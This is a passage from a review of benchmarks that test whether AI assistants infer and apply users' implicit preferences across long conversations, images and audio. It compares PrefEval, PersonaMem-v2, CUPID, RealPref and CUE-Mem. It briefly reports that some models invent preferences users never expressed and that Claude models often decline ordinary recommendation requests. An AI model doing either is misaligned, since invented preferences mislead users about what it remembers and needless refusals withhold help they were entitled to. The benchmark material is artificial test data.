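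None of the ten models exceeded 65% recall or 50% precision, so at least half of what even the best model attributed to the user was unsupported or belonged to another context. No F1 score was above 60%, and most were below 50%. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Mistral 7B, the smallest, which did worst.

Forgetting and a lack of initiative can explain little of this, because the histories are short and the models are prompted to look for a preference in the earlier sessions. That prompting also means the results are not zero-shot in PrefEval's sense. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise which sessions were relevant and to extract preferences from several rounds of feedback. CUPID also sets a harder target than most benchmarks, because each of its preferences contains about three requirements, whereas a dislike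 of spicy food contains only one.

The quality of the hints is another possible limit. Kim and colleagues had two annotators mark the user messages that expressed each preference, and accepted the preference as expressed if either annotator marked a message. They then revised about 9% of the items by hand. Requiring only one annotator is a lenient standard, so the items may include preferences that some readers would not recover in full.

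Models that described the preference better also tended to write replies that satisfied it better, with a correlation of 0.764. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation depends on inferring preferences. The correlation fits that view, but more capable models could also be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons.

### Preferences that surface in other tasks

In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) hide hints about users' preferences in unrelated tasks, unlike complaints, which are about the reply the user wants. An OpenAI report found that most people use ChatGPT as a tool, so they expect most preferences to surface while users are doing something else. For example, an email that a user wants polished might reveal what they like to eat. The assistant has to notice this while editing the email and remember it when the user asks where to have dinner.

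The benchmark, led by the same first author as PersonaMem, has 1,000 personas and more than 20,000 preferences. The cues appear in material such as emails, social-media posts, translations, photo queries and medical questions. Each preference gets a conversation of two to six turns, and the team joins these into histories of up to 32,000 tokens. Adding conversations about programming and mathematics brings the total to 128,000. GPT-5 wrote the questions, then removed those that a model could answer without the history and those with more than one defensible answer. About 30% remained. The benchmark itself has 5,000 questions, which a model can answer freely or by choosing from four replies.

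Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: the reasoning model o4-mini, two versions of GPT-4.1 (the full model and mini) and three versions of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano). They report scores of 37–48% for frontier models in the abstract, but 40–55% for the GPT-5 variants in the results section. They give precise overall scores only for GPT-5-Chat, which scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on free answers. Both scores fit either range.

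The abstract's range fits the rest of the paper better. Across all six models, accuracy on the user's own preferences averaged 42.1%. The team also trained a small model that scored 53.8% on multiple choice, and the paper describes it as better than GPT-5. That would not be true of every GPT-5 variant if one of them had reached 55%. For models the team did not train, 48% is therefore a safer best score to cite than 55%. On the four-option questions, GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%, or about 27% after correction for guessing.

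A breakdown by type of preference gives some idea of what the models relied on:

| Type of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of people like the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same throughout | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% |
| Belongs to somebody else | 17.5% |

To decide whether a preference was typical of a persona, the team showed the preference to a model on its own and asked what kind of person was likely to hold it. The preference counted as typical if the model's guess resembled the real persona. The 16-point gap between typical and atypical preferences suggests that the models often guessed from a stereotype of the user. In the formula score = k + (1 − k) × g, where g is the success rate without the preference, a stereotype raises g when it fits the user and lowers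 g when it doesn't.

The 17.5% concerns text that the user passes on but did not write. If a user asks for a translation of a friend's message about loving horror films, the message is evidence about the friend's tastes, but the models often attributed such preferences to the user. The reported spread around the average was 11.7 points either way. The problem is a natural consequence of this kind of cue, because an assistant that searches every email for hints about its user will also find hints about other people.

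Reasoning models did not stand out on PersonaMem, where o4-mini scored 48% and GPT-4.1 scored 52%. On PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues name GPT-5-mini and o4-mini among the leaders and credit their reasoning. They also found no significant gain from cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. Reasoning may help little when the user has stated the preference and more when the model has to infer it, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

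### One preference in four forms

Unlike PersonaMem, CUPID and PersonaMem-v2, RealPref presents the same preference both as a hint and as a plain statement, which is needed to isolate the effect of a hint. For RealPref, Guo and colleagues created 100 users with ten preferences each and wrote each of these 1,000 preferences in four ways: as a direct statement, a passing mention, a figurative remark and an experience spread over several sessions. They call the first two explicit and the other two implicit. Each user also has three preferences that never appear in the conversation but follow from the others, for a total of 1,300.

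In the figurative version, words such as "like", "prefer" and "dislike" are banned. A user who prefers science fiction to art films might say they don't get how people stay awake through *The Tree of Life*. The experience version spreads the evidence over two or three sessions, usually starting before the user has formed the preference. Guo and colleagues told GPT-4.1, which wrote the data, that no single session should be enough to infer the preference.

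RealPref's published example doesn't quite meet that standard. In the first session, the gym user admits to zoning out during treadmill and weights routines. In the second, she says that a flash-mob dance was "so much more fun than any gym session I've had". A reader who saw only the second session could make a good guess at her preference. In the figurative example, the scripted assistant also helps by remarking that gym routines can become a bit mechanical. The hints in RealPref are more indirect than those in PrefEval, but not very obscure.

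Guo and colleagues checked this with an "Easy Test", which showed people only the conversation containing the hint, immediately before the multiple-choice question. People chose correctly in 98% of cases for figurative remarks and 96% for experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, scored 97% and 96%. The multiple-choice format inflates these scores somewhat, since the same model did far better than chance when it saw no conversation at all. But it also scored 97% and 95% on the true-or-false version, where it did barely better than chance without the conversation. Even a weak model can therefore interpret the hints when they come just before the question and the question points to an answer.

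The main comparison uses free answers, no reminder and histories of about 37,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues plot the average scores for awareness, alignment and general quality, each from 1 to 5, in a chart, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are well ahead on all three. To find out which differences between the forms are reliable, the team used sign tests, which count how often one form beats another on the same item. The results fall into three groups:

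| Model | Direct statement beats the other three forms | Passing mention beats both implicit forms | Figurative remark beats experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

"Yes" means that the difference was significant for awareness, alignment and quality alike. An answer can be detailed and useful without taking the preference into account, so there may be a real drop in awareness or alignment even where the result is "No". Guo and colleagues say the GPT-5 models' performance keeps declining from direct statements through to experiences, but their own test shows no reliable difference between the two implicit forms.

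Indirect hints lowered the weakest models' scores least. Guo and colleagues suspect that these models don't actively look for or follow preferences when they write a free answer, so it makes no difference how the user expressed them. The formula gives the same result. If k, the share of items on which the model uses the preference, is close to zero for every form, then the score is always close to g. PrefEval's 2024 models showed a similar pattern, since their scores on the three forms differed only once a reminder had raised them.

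A small follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Using longer histories of 142,000 tokens, the team gave Qwen3-235B, one of the models with no reliable decline, the five earlier turns that a search had rated most similar to the question. With this help finding the preference, its awareness score fell from 4.45 for direct statements to 3.89 for figurative remarks and 3.70 for experiences. Part of this decline may come from the search, since a direct statement about gyms shares more words with a question about exercise than a story about a flash mob does.

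The drop from explicit to implicit preferences therefore reflects GPT-5's competence with stated preferences as well as its weakness with implied ones. Its score had further to fall because it was using the stated preferences. A future model could also score about the same on every form because it handles them all well, so a small gap between explicit and implicit scores means little without the scores themselves.

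RealPref's true-or-false questions show more clearly how far apart the models are. On preferences revealed through experience, GPT-5 mini answered 81.5% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, averaged over repeated runs on 30% of the items. After correction for guessing, the scores are 63% and 36%. Both models are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a good result here.

### Cues in pictures and background noise

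The hints so far reach the model mainly as text. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice evidence in images and voice messages that neither the user nor the assistant mentions. For example, a user might send selfies with pet supplies at the edge of the frame or behind them, or voice messages with a cat meowing in the background. One such detail proves little, so each implicit preference appears in at least three events.

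The benchmark has 20 simulated users, each with about 32 sessions, and contains 496 images and 2,228 audio clips in all. Its 2,674 four-option questions cover four tasks: recalling a person, pet or object; recognising a lasting habit or taste; choosing a recommendation; and declining to answer when the history has no evidence. Only the second and third tasks concern preferences in the sense used here. Hu and colleagues report an average over the first three tasks and leave out the fourth because it measures restraint.

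Most of the memory systems they tested work with text only, so other models first wrote captions for the images and sounds. The team also tested models that take in the images and audio directly. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with human scores for comparison:

| Who answered, and from what | Explicit cues | Implicit cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without the history | 29.3 | 27.7 |
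| GPT-5.4-mini with its best memory system, from captions | 74.8 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini given the relevant cues in words | 83.4 | 78.4 |
| People, from the full history with captions | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B with search, from original images and audio | 79.3 | 51.4 |
| People, from the full history with original images and audio | 80.2 | 54.2 |
| People given only the relevant images and audio | 94.2 | 87.9 |

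With captions, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by about 33 points when the cues moved into the background, while people's scores barely fell. The captions therefore seem to have kept most of the evidence, and the model failed to find it or put it together. Hu and colleagues identify preserving and retrieving scattered cues as the main problem. When they gave the same model the relevant cues in words, it did nearly as well as people who had read everything.

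People who went through the original images and recordings answered only 54.2% of the implicit questions correctly, little better than Qwen3-Omni's 51.4%. On recommendations alone, people scored 57.1% and the model 56.3%. A caption that lists a food bowl in the corner of a selfie makes the bowl much easier to notice than it is in the image. The original media test something that people are not good at either, at least when nobody has told them what to look for. It is doubtful that users would expect an assistant to notice such details, or even want it to.

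Hu and colleagues warn that the explicit and implicit questions aren't matched pairs, so the 33-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the form of the cue. In the fourth task, on questions that the history can't answer, systems built on GPT-5.4-mini correctly declined an average of 38% of the explicit cases and 80% of the implicit ones. Hu and colleagues think the implicit rate was higher because the systems missed the background cues and refused by default, not because they showed better judgement.

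### The benchmarks side by side

These benchmarks define "implicit" differently. Jiang and colleagues list PrefEval among the benchmarks with implicit preferences and LongMemEval among those without, although LongMemEval's simulated users mention most facts only indirectly. Guo and colleagues would reclassify much of PrefEval as explicit. CUE-Mem counts any cue with a source in the dialogue as explicit, so every form in RealPref would be explicit too. A model's score "on implicit preferences" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which benchmark and kind of cue it comes from.

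The scores in the next table cannot be compared across rows because the tasks differ in how high a model can score by guessing. CUPID's prompt also includes an instruction to look for a preference, while PrefEval's zero-shot prompt doesn't. Each benchmark tested a different set of models, and the models span about two years. A higher score further down the table therefore doesn't show that subtler hints are easier or that assistants have improved. Only PrefEval and RealPref express the same preference in several forms, so they offer the best evidence of how much indirectness itself lowers scores.

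| Benchmark | Kind of cue | Length of history | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, February 2025 | Passing mention | About 3,000 tokens in the test cited | Free answer | 10.7% (Mistral 7B, zero-shot) |
| PersonaMem, April 2025 | Statements that the user later revises | 128,000 tokens in the test cited | Four options | 52% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5) |
| CUPID, August 2025 | Complaints about earlier replies | About 8,200 tokens | Describing the preference | Under 50% precision and 65% recall |
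| PersonaMem-v2, December 2025 | Traces in emails, translations and other tasks | 32,000 or 128,000 tokens | Four options or free answer | 48% (top of the abstract's range for untrained models) |
| RealPref, March 2026 | Experience over several sessions | About 37,000 tokens in the test cited | True or false | 81.5% (GPT-5 mini, the higher of two models in repeated runs) |
| CUE-Mem, September 2026 | Background objects and sounds | About 32 sessions | Four options | 51.4% (Qwen3-Omni-30B, implicit cues) |

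## Do assistants forget the preference, or fail to use it?

Suppose an assistant recommends a carbonara restaurant in Rome to a user with a gluten intolerance. The assistant may never have inferred the intolerance from what the user said, it may no longer have been able to find the remark in the conversation, or it may have been able to find the remark easily but still given a stock answer. The reply looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to vary the conditions and see how the score changes.

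"Forgetting" here means that the model gets worse at picking one relevant sentence out of a hundred thousand tokens of other text. The model still has access to that sentence, because the conversations fit in the context window.

The three explanations predict different results when researchers add a reminder, show the model the passage again, or offer it ready-made replies:

| Why the assistant fails | Adding a reminder | Showing the passage again | Offering options |
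|---|---|---|---|
| It never inferred the preference | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain, if an option names what matters to the user |
| It cannot find the cue | A gain that shrinks as the history grows | Large gain | Some gain, because the options give it words to look for |
| It has the preference but does not apply it | Large gain at any length | Large gain, but no larger than from the reminder | Large gain, because the options point to what is at stake |

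In both PrefEval and RealPref, the prompt that shows the model earlier passages also asks it to follow the user's preferences, so retrieval includes a reminder. A test of whether the model had trouble locating the cue should therefore compare its retrieval score with its score when given only the reminder, not with its zero-shot score.

For most items in these two benchmarks, inferring the preference seems to be the smallest problem. Even a weak model interpreted nearly all of RealPref's hints correctly when they came right before the question. At 10 turns in PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet with a reminder followed more than 90% of the preferences that users revealed through choices or asides. Smaller models had more difficulty. Llama 3 8B scored 27 points lower on asides than on stated preferences, which suggests that it often failed to recognise an aside as a preference. Inference is also a bigger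 problem in CUPID, where even strong models that were given short histories and told to look for a preference recovered less than two thirds of it.

### What one added sentence recovers

PrefEval's reminder comes right after the test question and is a request to take the earlier discussion into account and give an answer "that is consistent with my preference". It doesn't include the preference or its topic, so it can't supply information the model has forgotten.

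Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore already find and follow the preferences behind its jump from 13.4% to 99.0% at 10 turns, but it did not act on them until the user asked.

The preference was also available to Llama 3 70B, although the model scored only 45.7% with the reminder at the same length. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked it to criticise and rewrite its own answer, which, like the reminder, gave it no new information about the preference. A low score with a reminder therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the preference.

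The evidence is more varied for the four newer models, which Zhao and colleagues tested on the 56 restaurant questions only. With a reminder, their accuracy was:

| Model | 10 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 2% |

The o1-preview result is the clearest case of a model failing to apply preferences it could still retrieve. At 300 turns, it followed 8 of the 56 preferences without the reminder and 55 with it. About 100,000 tokens of filler had barely affected the model's ability to find the cue when reminded, but had made it much less likely to do so without the reminder.

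Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern. The reminder raised its score to 91% in the short conversation but did not help in the long one, which is consistent with the model no longer being able to find the cue. GPT-4o's drop to 23% also fits this explanation, but that figure is as doubtful as the model's zero-shot score at 300 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is harder to interpret because it scored only 45% even at 10 turns. It may have declined to answer, as other Claude models often did when given such prompts, and PrefEval counts that as a failure.

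### When the model needs to see the passage again

For retrieval, Zhao and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, which converts passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The system compares the test question with every earlier exchange and adds the five closest matches to the prompt.

They also tried two other methods. In self-critique, the model writes an ordinary answer, reviews in two sentences whether it respected the user's preferences, and then rewrites it. In the example method, the prompt first shows five good replies to other users with other preferences, each with the reasoning behind it. Average accuracy on stated preferences, in percent at 10, 70 and 300 turns, was:

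| Model | Reminder | Retrieval | Self-critique | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0 / 86.8 / 54.9 | 92.2 / 77.7 / 69.8 | 93.3 / 63.1 / 21.6 | 79.2 / 34.1 / 25.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7 / 48.3 / 31.8 | 84.7 / 63.0 / 51.4 | 91.1 / 40.5 / 18.9 | 77.1 / 33.9 / 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5 / – / – | 88.1 / – / – | 74.0 / – / – | 46.3 / – / – |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.7 / – / – | 84.6 / – / – | 87.0 / – / – | 49.2 / – / – |
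| Mistral 7B | 89.6 / 46.2 / – | 91.0 / 73.0 / – | 90.4 / 21.1 / – | 56.2 / 46.3 / – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4 / 80.0 / – | 90.6 / 70.5 / – | 80.8 / 41.1 / – | 86.4 / 58.5 / – |

Claude 3 Sonnet does better with the reminder than with retrieval at 10 and 70 turns, but 15 points worse at 300. At 70 turns, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B already do better with retrieval, while Mixtral 8x7B still does better with the reminder. Models therefore start having trouble finding the cue at different conversation lengths, some far shorter than the context window.

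Claude 3 Sonnet's scores allow a rough breakdown of its failures at 300 turns. It followed 8% of preferences without help. The reminder added 47 points, a fair estimate of the preferences the model could find but didn't apply. Retrieval added another 15 points, presumably for preferences the model couldn't find on its own. On average, no method recovered the remaining 30%. At 10 turns, the reminder alone added 86 points and left only 1% unrecovered. The longer conversation therefore made preferences harder to find, but failure to apply an available preference was still the largest part of the problem that the experiments could identify.

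The scores for single topics show that the breakdown oversimplifies by treating each method as fixing every failure the previous one fixed, plus some more. At 300 turns, retrieval raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 43% to 88% on hotels and from 40% to 84% on vehicles. But it added only two points on restaurants, and on diet it scored 26%, well below the reminder's 46%.

The wording of the cues may explain much of this. In one vehicle item, the user refuses to drive non-electric vehicles and later asks for a car recommendation. Both messages are about vehicles, so a similarity search should connect them. In a restaurant item, the user mentions a severe peanut allergy and later asks for authentic Thai restaurants. Peanuts are common in Thai cooking, but the search must rely on the general resemblance between two short texts, and any filler exchange that mentions restaurants or travel competes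 with the allergy message.

Finding the passage didn't guarantee a better answer either. When Zhao and colleagues retrieved ten exchanges instead of five, the search found the cue more often, but accuracy didn't rise to match. They suspect the additional exchanges distracted the model. Similar distraction could explain why retrieval did worse than the reminder in many short conversations. The retrieval prompt also includes a warning that the exchanges might all be unhelpful, which could lead the model to disregard them.

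*Locomo-Plus* (2026), an extension of the LoCoMo memory test, deliberately makes the relevant cues harder to find. The cues hint at a speaker's state, goal or value, and the later questions bear little surface resemblance to them. *JustMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system, compares results on the two tests. Competing systems scored between 33 and 50 percentage points lower on Locomo-Plus than on LoCoMo, and the best of them, MemOS, scored 31.7% on the newer test. JustMem itself lost 17 points and scored 62.6%. The paper attributes the difference to methods that rely on similarity between question and cue. That is plausible, but some of the drop may come from difficulty applying the information rather than finding it, because most LoCoMo questions ask for a fact, while the newer ones require the model to act on a hint.

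### Why the more elaborate prompts did worse

Zhao and colleagues were surprised that the plain reminder generally beat self-critique and worked examples. The prompt with worked examples also ends by asking the model to consider the user's preferences, yet it scored 20 points lower than the plain reminder for Claude 3 Sonnet at 10 turns. This model evidently did not need to be shown how to follow a preference, and the examples placed five other people's preferences between the user's preference and the model's response.

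Self-critique worked well in short conversations when the user had stated the preference. At 10 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 93.3% with self-critique on stated preferences, but only 43.3% on those implied by a choice and 47.0% on those implied by an aside. With the reminder, the same model scored above 90% on all three types, so it could interpret the hints but overlooked them when reviewing its own answer. One reason may be that the critique request refers to preferences "stated earlier in the conversation", and a user who picks the salad bar hasn't stated one. Another is that the model has already written a generic answer and may tend to keep it.

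Self-critique also failed badly in long conversations, where Claude 3 Sonnet scored 21.6%. A model that cannot find the preference cannot check its answer against it. In the multiple-choice task, several models did worse with self-critique than with no help. Zhao and colleagues read the critiques and found that when a model had failed to retrieve the preference, it tended to invent one and switch to another option at random.

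### How the mistakes change

PrefEval's judge sorts failed replies into four types, and the share of each type also helps show what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues examined these shares in detail for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B, on stated preferences at 10 turns.

In the zero-shot setting, most failures were responses that violated the preference and showed no awareness of any preference. We can't tell from these failures alone whether the model forgot the preference or failed to use it, since it would recommend carbonara without comment in either case. But the model scored nearly perfectly when given a reminder, which shows that it could still use the preference but didn't do so unprompted.

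With the reminder and the other methods, unaware violations became much rarer, and three other kinds of failure made up a larger share. Some replies correctly stated the user's preference but then recommended something that violated it. Zhao and colleagues take these contradictions as a sign that a model can retrieve a preference and still be unable to base an answer on it. Other replies invented a preference the user had never expressed. Claude 3 Sonnet also often declined to answer on the grounds that it had no information about what the user liked.

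When a prompt reminds the model that the user has a preference and the model can't find it, one would expect the model to invent one or refuse. Without the reminder, the same model would probably have given a stock answer, which the judge would have recorded as an unaware violation. The reminder makes it visible that the model lacks the information. A refusal at least discloses this to the user, whereas an invented preference may convince them that the assistant remembers them.

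These shares are weak evidence of how common each mistake is. With the reminder at 10 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet failed only about 1% of items, or roughly ten replies in a thousand. Since the judge has a 5% error rate, a few misjudged replies could change the whole distribution. The trend over longer conversations is more reliable because it is based on more failures. Inventions and refusals both became more frequent as the filler grew, especially refusals in the Claude models. Retrieval reduced the inventions, as expected if they happen because the model doesn't find the cue.

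### Writing an answer and choosing one

If a model has a preference and fails to apply it, a list of options should help even though the conversation stays the same. PrefEval gives both tasks to the same models at the same lengths. Claude 3 Sonnet's results on stated preferences are below, with the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing in brackets:

| Length of prompt | Free answer, zero-shot | Multiple choice, zero-shot | Free answer, reminder | Multiple choice, reminder |
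|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 13% | 74% (65%) | 99% | 96% (95%) |
| 23,000 tokens | 8% | 57% (43%) | 87% | 90% (87%) |
| 103,000 tokens | 8% | – | 55% | 74% (65%) |

Without a reminder of the preference, the model did far better at choosing from a list of answers than at writing its own. With a reminder, it did almost equally well on both tasks at 3,000 and 23,000 tokens. Most of the gap without a reminder therefore arises because the options and the wording of the question act as a reminder themselves.

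At 103,000 tokens, a gap of about ten points between multiple choice and free answers returns despite the reminder. The options may also be helping the model find the cue. In the item about makeup primers, "silicone-free" gives the model something more specific to look for than "makeup primer". If so, retrieval should close the gap. With the retrieved passages in the prompt, the model scored 70% on free answers and 71% on multiple choice after correction (78% before).

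However, if the right option stands out for other reasons, the corrected scores are too high, and the close match at the two shorter lengths is partly coincidence.

Guo and colleagues propose a similar comparison to diagnose an assistant's failures. If the assistant does badly on the choice tasks, it probably failed to recognise, store or find the preference. If it does well on those tasks but its free answers ignore the preference, it fails to use the preference unprompted. If its answers mention the preference but the advice doesn't fit, it planned the reply poorly. They offer this as guidance for developers and do not report how the failures on RealPref divide among the three causes. The scheme could also mislead, because seeing the options can prompt a model to find a preference it would not have found otherwise.

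### More preferences, better adherence

In one PrefEval experiment, Zhao and colleagues inserted additional preferences on other topics at even intervals through the conversation and then asked about the first one. Claude 3 Sonnet, when given a reminder, followed the first preference more often as the number of others increased. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences simply get lost as a conversation gets longer.

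The researchers next used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write preferences that contradicted the tested one, for five topics, and added them to the conversation while keeping its length at 100 turns. Adherence to the tested preference was highest when the history also contained a conflicting preference, lower when it contained an unrelated one, and lowest when it contained no other preference.

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that several preferences together act as a broader constraint, which leads the model to attend more to each of them. On that view, a single remark in a long conversation looks incidental, while five or six of the same kind show that the user expects personal advice. For conflicting preferences, a simpler explanation is also possible. They concern the same topic as the question, so they give the model a second passage that leads it to the subject.

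The conflict experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because the preference under test always came after the one that contradicted it, so a model could pass by following whichever came last. Passing didn't require determining whether the user had changed their mind, had different tastes for different occasions, or was speaking loosely. PersonaMem tests that more directly, and the 15 models there identified the user's latest preference only 43% of the time. The experiment with unrelated preferences used one model from early 2024, which had been given the reminder to look for preferences. It therefore doesn't show whether additional preferences would also make an assistant use preferences without a reminder.

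If assistants followed preferences better when a conversation contained more of them, PrefEval's usual set-up, which places one preference among strangers' chats, would be harder than real use. RealPref is closer to real use in this respect because each simulated user reveals ten preferences. Assistants' scores on it still fall as the history grows, so having more preferences does not cancel the effect of length.

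### Length against distance

In PrefEval the cue normally comes at the start, so each turn of filler both lengthens the conversation and moves the cue further from the question. Guo and colleagues separated length from distance in tests that used preferences revealed through experience, free-form answers and no reminder.

They first lengthened the history from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 by scattering filler among the user's own sessions. Scores for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell at each step, and every drop was significant in sign tests for awareness, alignment and quality. Qwen3-235B had a drop that was significant on all three measures only at the first step, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had none. As with the different forms of hint, scores had little room to fall for the models that seldom used the preference.

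The team then kept the total at 142,000 tokens but moved the 105,000 tokens of filler, previously scattered, to the end. This increased the distance between the question and a cue in the middle of the user's sessions from about 71,000 tokens to about 124,000. Scores fell further, but the drop was significant only for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the two weaker models.

Distance therefore affects the GPT-5 models independently of length. The experiment may understate this effect, because moving the filler to the end also brings the user's own sessions closer together, which should help a model combine hints from two or three of them. The evidence on length is less clear, because scattering more filler also pushes most cues further back, and RealPref has no pair of histories that differ in length but keep the cues at the same distance.

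After months of use, an assistant will have many cues from far back in the conversation. For example, the user may have mentioned a food allergy in spring and asked only about spreadsheets since then.

To find out how distance affects models, Guo and colleagues repeated the 142,000-token test with either a reminder, three worked examples or retrieval. All three prompts contained the same request to recall the user's preference. They improved GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini by similar amounts, so these models could still find the cue and mainly needed prompting to use it. Retrieval helped Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly more than the other two methods did.

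With 210,000 tokens of filler added at the end, bringing the history to 247,000 tokens, retrieval became the best method for the GPT-5 models as well, even though the whole history still fitted in their 400,000-token context window. Like Claude 3 Sonnet in PrefEval, they went from failing to apply the preference to struggling to find it. The tests differ too much to say how far the length at which this shift happens has moved since 2024, but for GPT-5 it is somewhere beyond 142,000 tokens, even with hints spread over several sessions.

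The choice of method makes little difference to total prompt length in conversations of this size. In a sample of the 142,000-token runs, the reminder added about 35 tokens to the prompt, retrieval about 1,200 and the examples about 2,100. Guo and colleagues recommend the reminder wherever it works about as well as the others.

A small additional experiment tested whether it helps to infer preferences in advance. Mem0, a memory system, used GPT-5 mini to turn the conversations into notes, and Qwen3-235B then answered with the relevant notes in its prompt. On directly stated preferences, Qwen3-235B scored 4.48 out of 5 for awareness, almost the same as with retrieved passages. On preferences revealed through experience, it scored 4.29 with notes, compared with 3.70 with retrieved passages. A note can put the conclusion in one place, whereas a search returns separate fragments that the model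 has to combine. But GPT-5 mini is a stronger model than Qwen3-235B, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen3-235B would have gained as much from its own notes.

### Asking for the fact, then asking for help

The most direct way to separate memory from use is to test both on the same material. Several studies from 2026 do this by first asking the assistant what it knows about the user or the situation, then giving it a request where that knowledge matters.

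Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, built such a test from 50 real group chats in which an assistant took part, with about 80,000 messages in all. Some questions ask what the group agreed, and others ask the assistant to do something. In one example, from a group planning a trip, the assistant has to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reply uses the revised departure date, even though the request doesn't mention that the date has changed. The team kept a request only if access to the history improved the answer.

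The best memory system was slightly better at recalling facts from the history than the same underlying model reading the whole conversation (0.621 against 0.570), but much worse at using them to help with requests (0.247 against 0.431). The notes a memory system selects may be enough to answer a question about one fact but leave out the surrounding details that an open-ended request depends on.

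Recall and use scores can't be subtracted from each other, because a judge counts correct facts for recall and applies a rubric for use. The requests were also more complicated, with only 22% depending on a single memory, compared with 56% of the recall questions. Most of the memories are group facts, such as dates and prices, rather than preferences. The reversal between the two systems is still informative, because both answered the same questions.

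*We Are What We Remember* (2026) studies characters in long fictional dialogues. It compares direct questions about a memory with situations where the memory should shape what the character says. Even the best memory system did 20.1 percentage points worse in those situations than on the direct questions. Among the failures the researchers inspected, the memory was missing from the model's input in 36 cases and present but unused in 64. The study tests memories of a character's past rather than a user's preferences, but the split resembles the rough breakdown of Claude 3 Sonnet's failures at 300 turns, where the model also failed to use the preference more often than it lacked access to it.

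The test that deals most directly with preferences is *BenchPreS* (2026), which gives models a stored user profile and checks whether they apply its preferences only where the context calls for it. When asked, all ten models recalled every preference in the test correctly. *BenchPreS* concludes that the models did poorly because they misjudged when a preference applied, not because they failed to retrieve it. Their perfect recall rules out forgetting as the explanation, but it is less impressive than it would be in PrefEval or RealPref, because there were only ten profiles and the models did not have to search through a long conversation.

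Assistants can also fail in the opposite way from PrefEval's, by applying a preference when they shouldn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the stored preference and the wording of the request the same and changes only the circumstances, such as who the recommendation is for, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not the other. When eight models wrote their own replies, they got both versions right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs, and they kept applying the preference in both even under a stricter prompt. For example, a user who dislikes jazz may be planning the New Orleans trip for a friend who loves it. PrefEval's reminder, which asks only for an answer that fits the user's preference, would then push an assistant towards the wrong itinerary.

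## What raises the scores, and does the gain carry over?

A reminder helps only while it is in the prompt, so someone has to add it to every request. Researchers have also tried changes that last, by training the model further or by giving it a memory that persists between conversations. Both can raise scores a lot, but users will benefit only if the gain carries over to topics, histories and kinds of question that the developers did not train on.

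### Training a model on its own reminded answers

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on PrefEval. To create the training examples, they had the model answer the questions under the easiest conditions, with a reminder and no filler after the preference. They then removed the reminder, inserted 0, 5 or 10 turns of filler, and trained the model to give the same answers.

Mistral 7B could already write suitable answers when reminded of a preference, and the training taught it to answer the same way without the reminder. It did not have to learn which restaurants serve gluten-free food, for example. This training suits short PrefEval conversations, where models mostly failed to apply preferences that they could still find. It would do little for a preference that the model can't infer even when reminded, because there would be no good answer to copy.

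Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 16 of the 20 topics and tested it on the other four. With no reminder, it did better on those four than the untrained model did with retrieval, previously the best method. They show the size of the lead only in a chart. If these four topics are typical, the lead can't have been large at 10 turns, since retrieval had already brought Mistral 7B to 91.0% across all 20. There was more room for improvement at 70 turns, where retrieval scored 73.0%.

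The gain also carried over to longer conversations. A model trained with 10 turns of filler followed preferences across 70 turns much better than models trained with less filler. But Zhao and colleagues report no results for the trained model at 300 turns or on any other benchmark.

Every PrefEval item includes a user preference that is relevant to the question. A model trained only on these items gets no examples where it should ignore the preference, so it may learn to apply preferences even when they are irrelevant.

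To see what training had changed inside the model, the team looked at its attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it produces a new one. After training, the weight on the passage containing the preference was up to 4.97% higher, which fits the idea that the model now draws on that passage when it answers.

The increase is weak evidence that the model is using the user's remark, because the figure is the largest among the test examples, not a typical one. A model can also put weight on a passage that has no effect on its answer, or pick up the same information indirectly from later tokens. Changing the remark would be a better test. If "I don't like jazz" becomes "I don't like seafood" and the New Orleans itinerary changes to match, the model is using the remark.

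### Rewarding answers that fit the user

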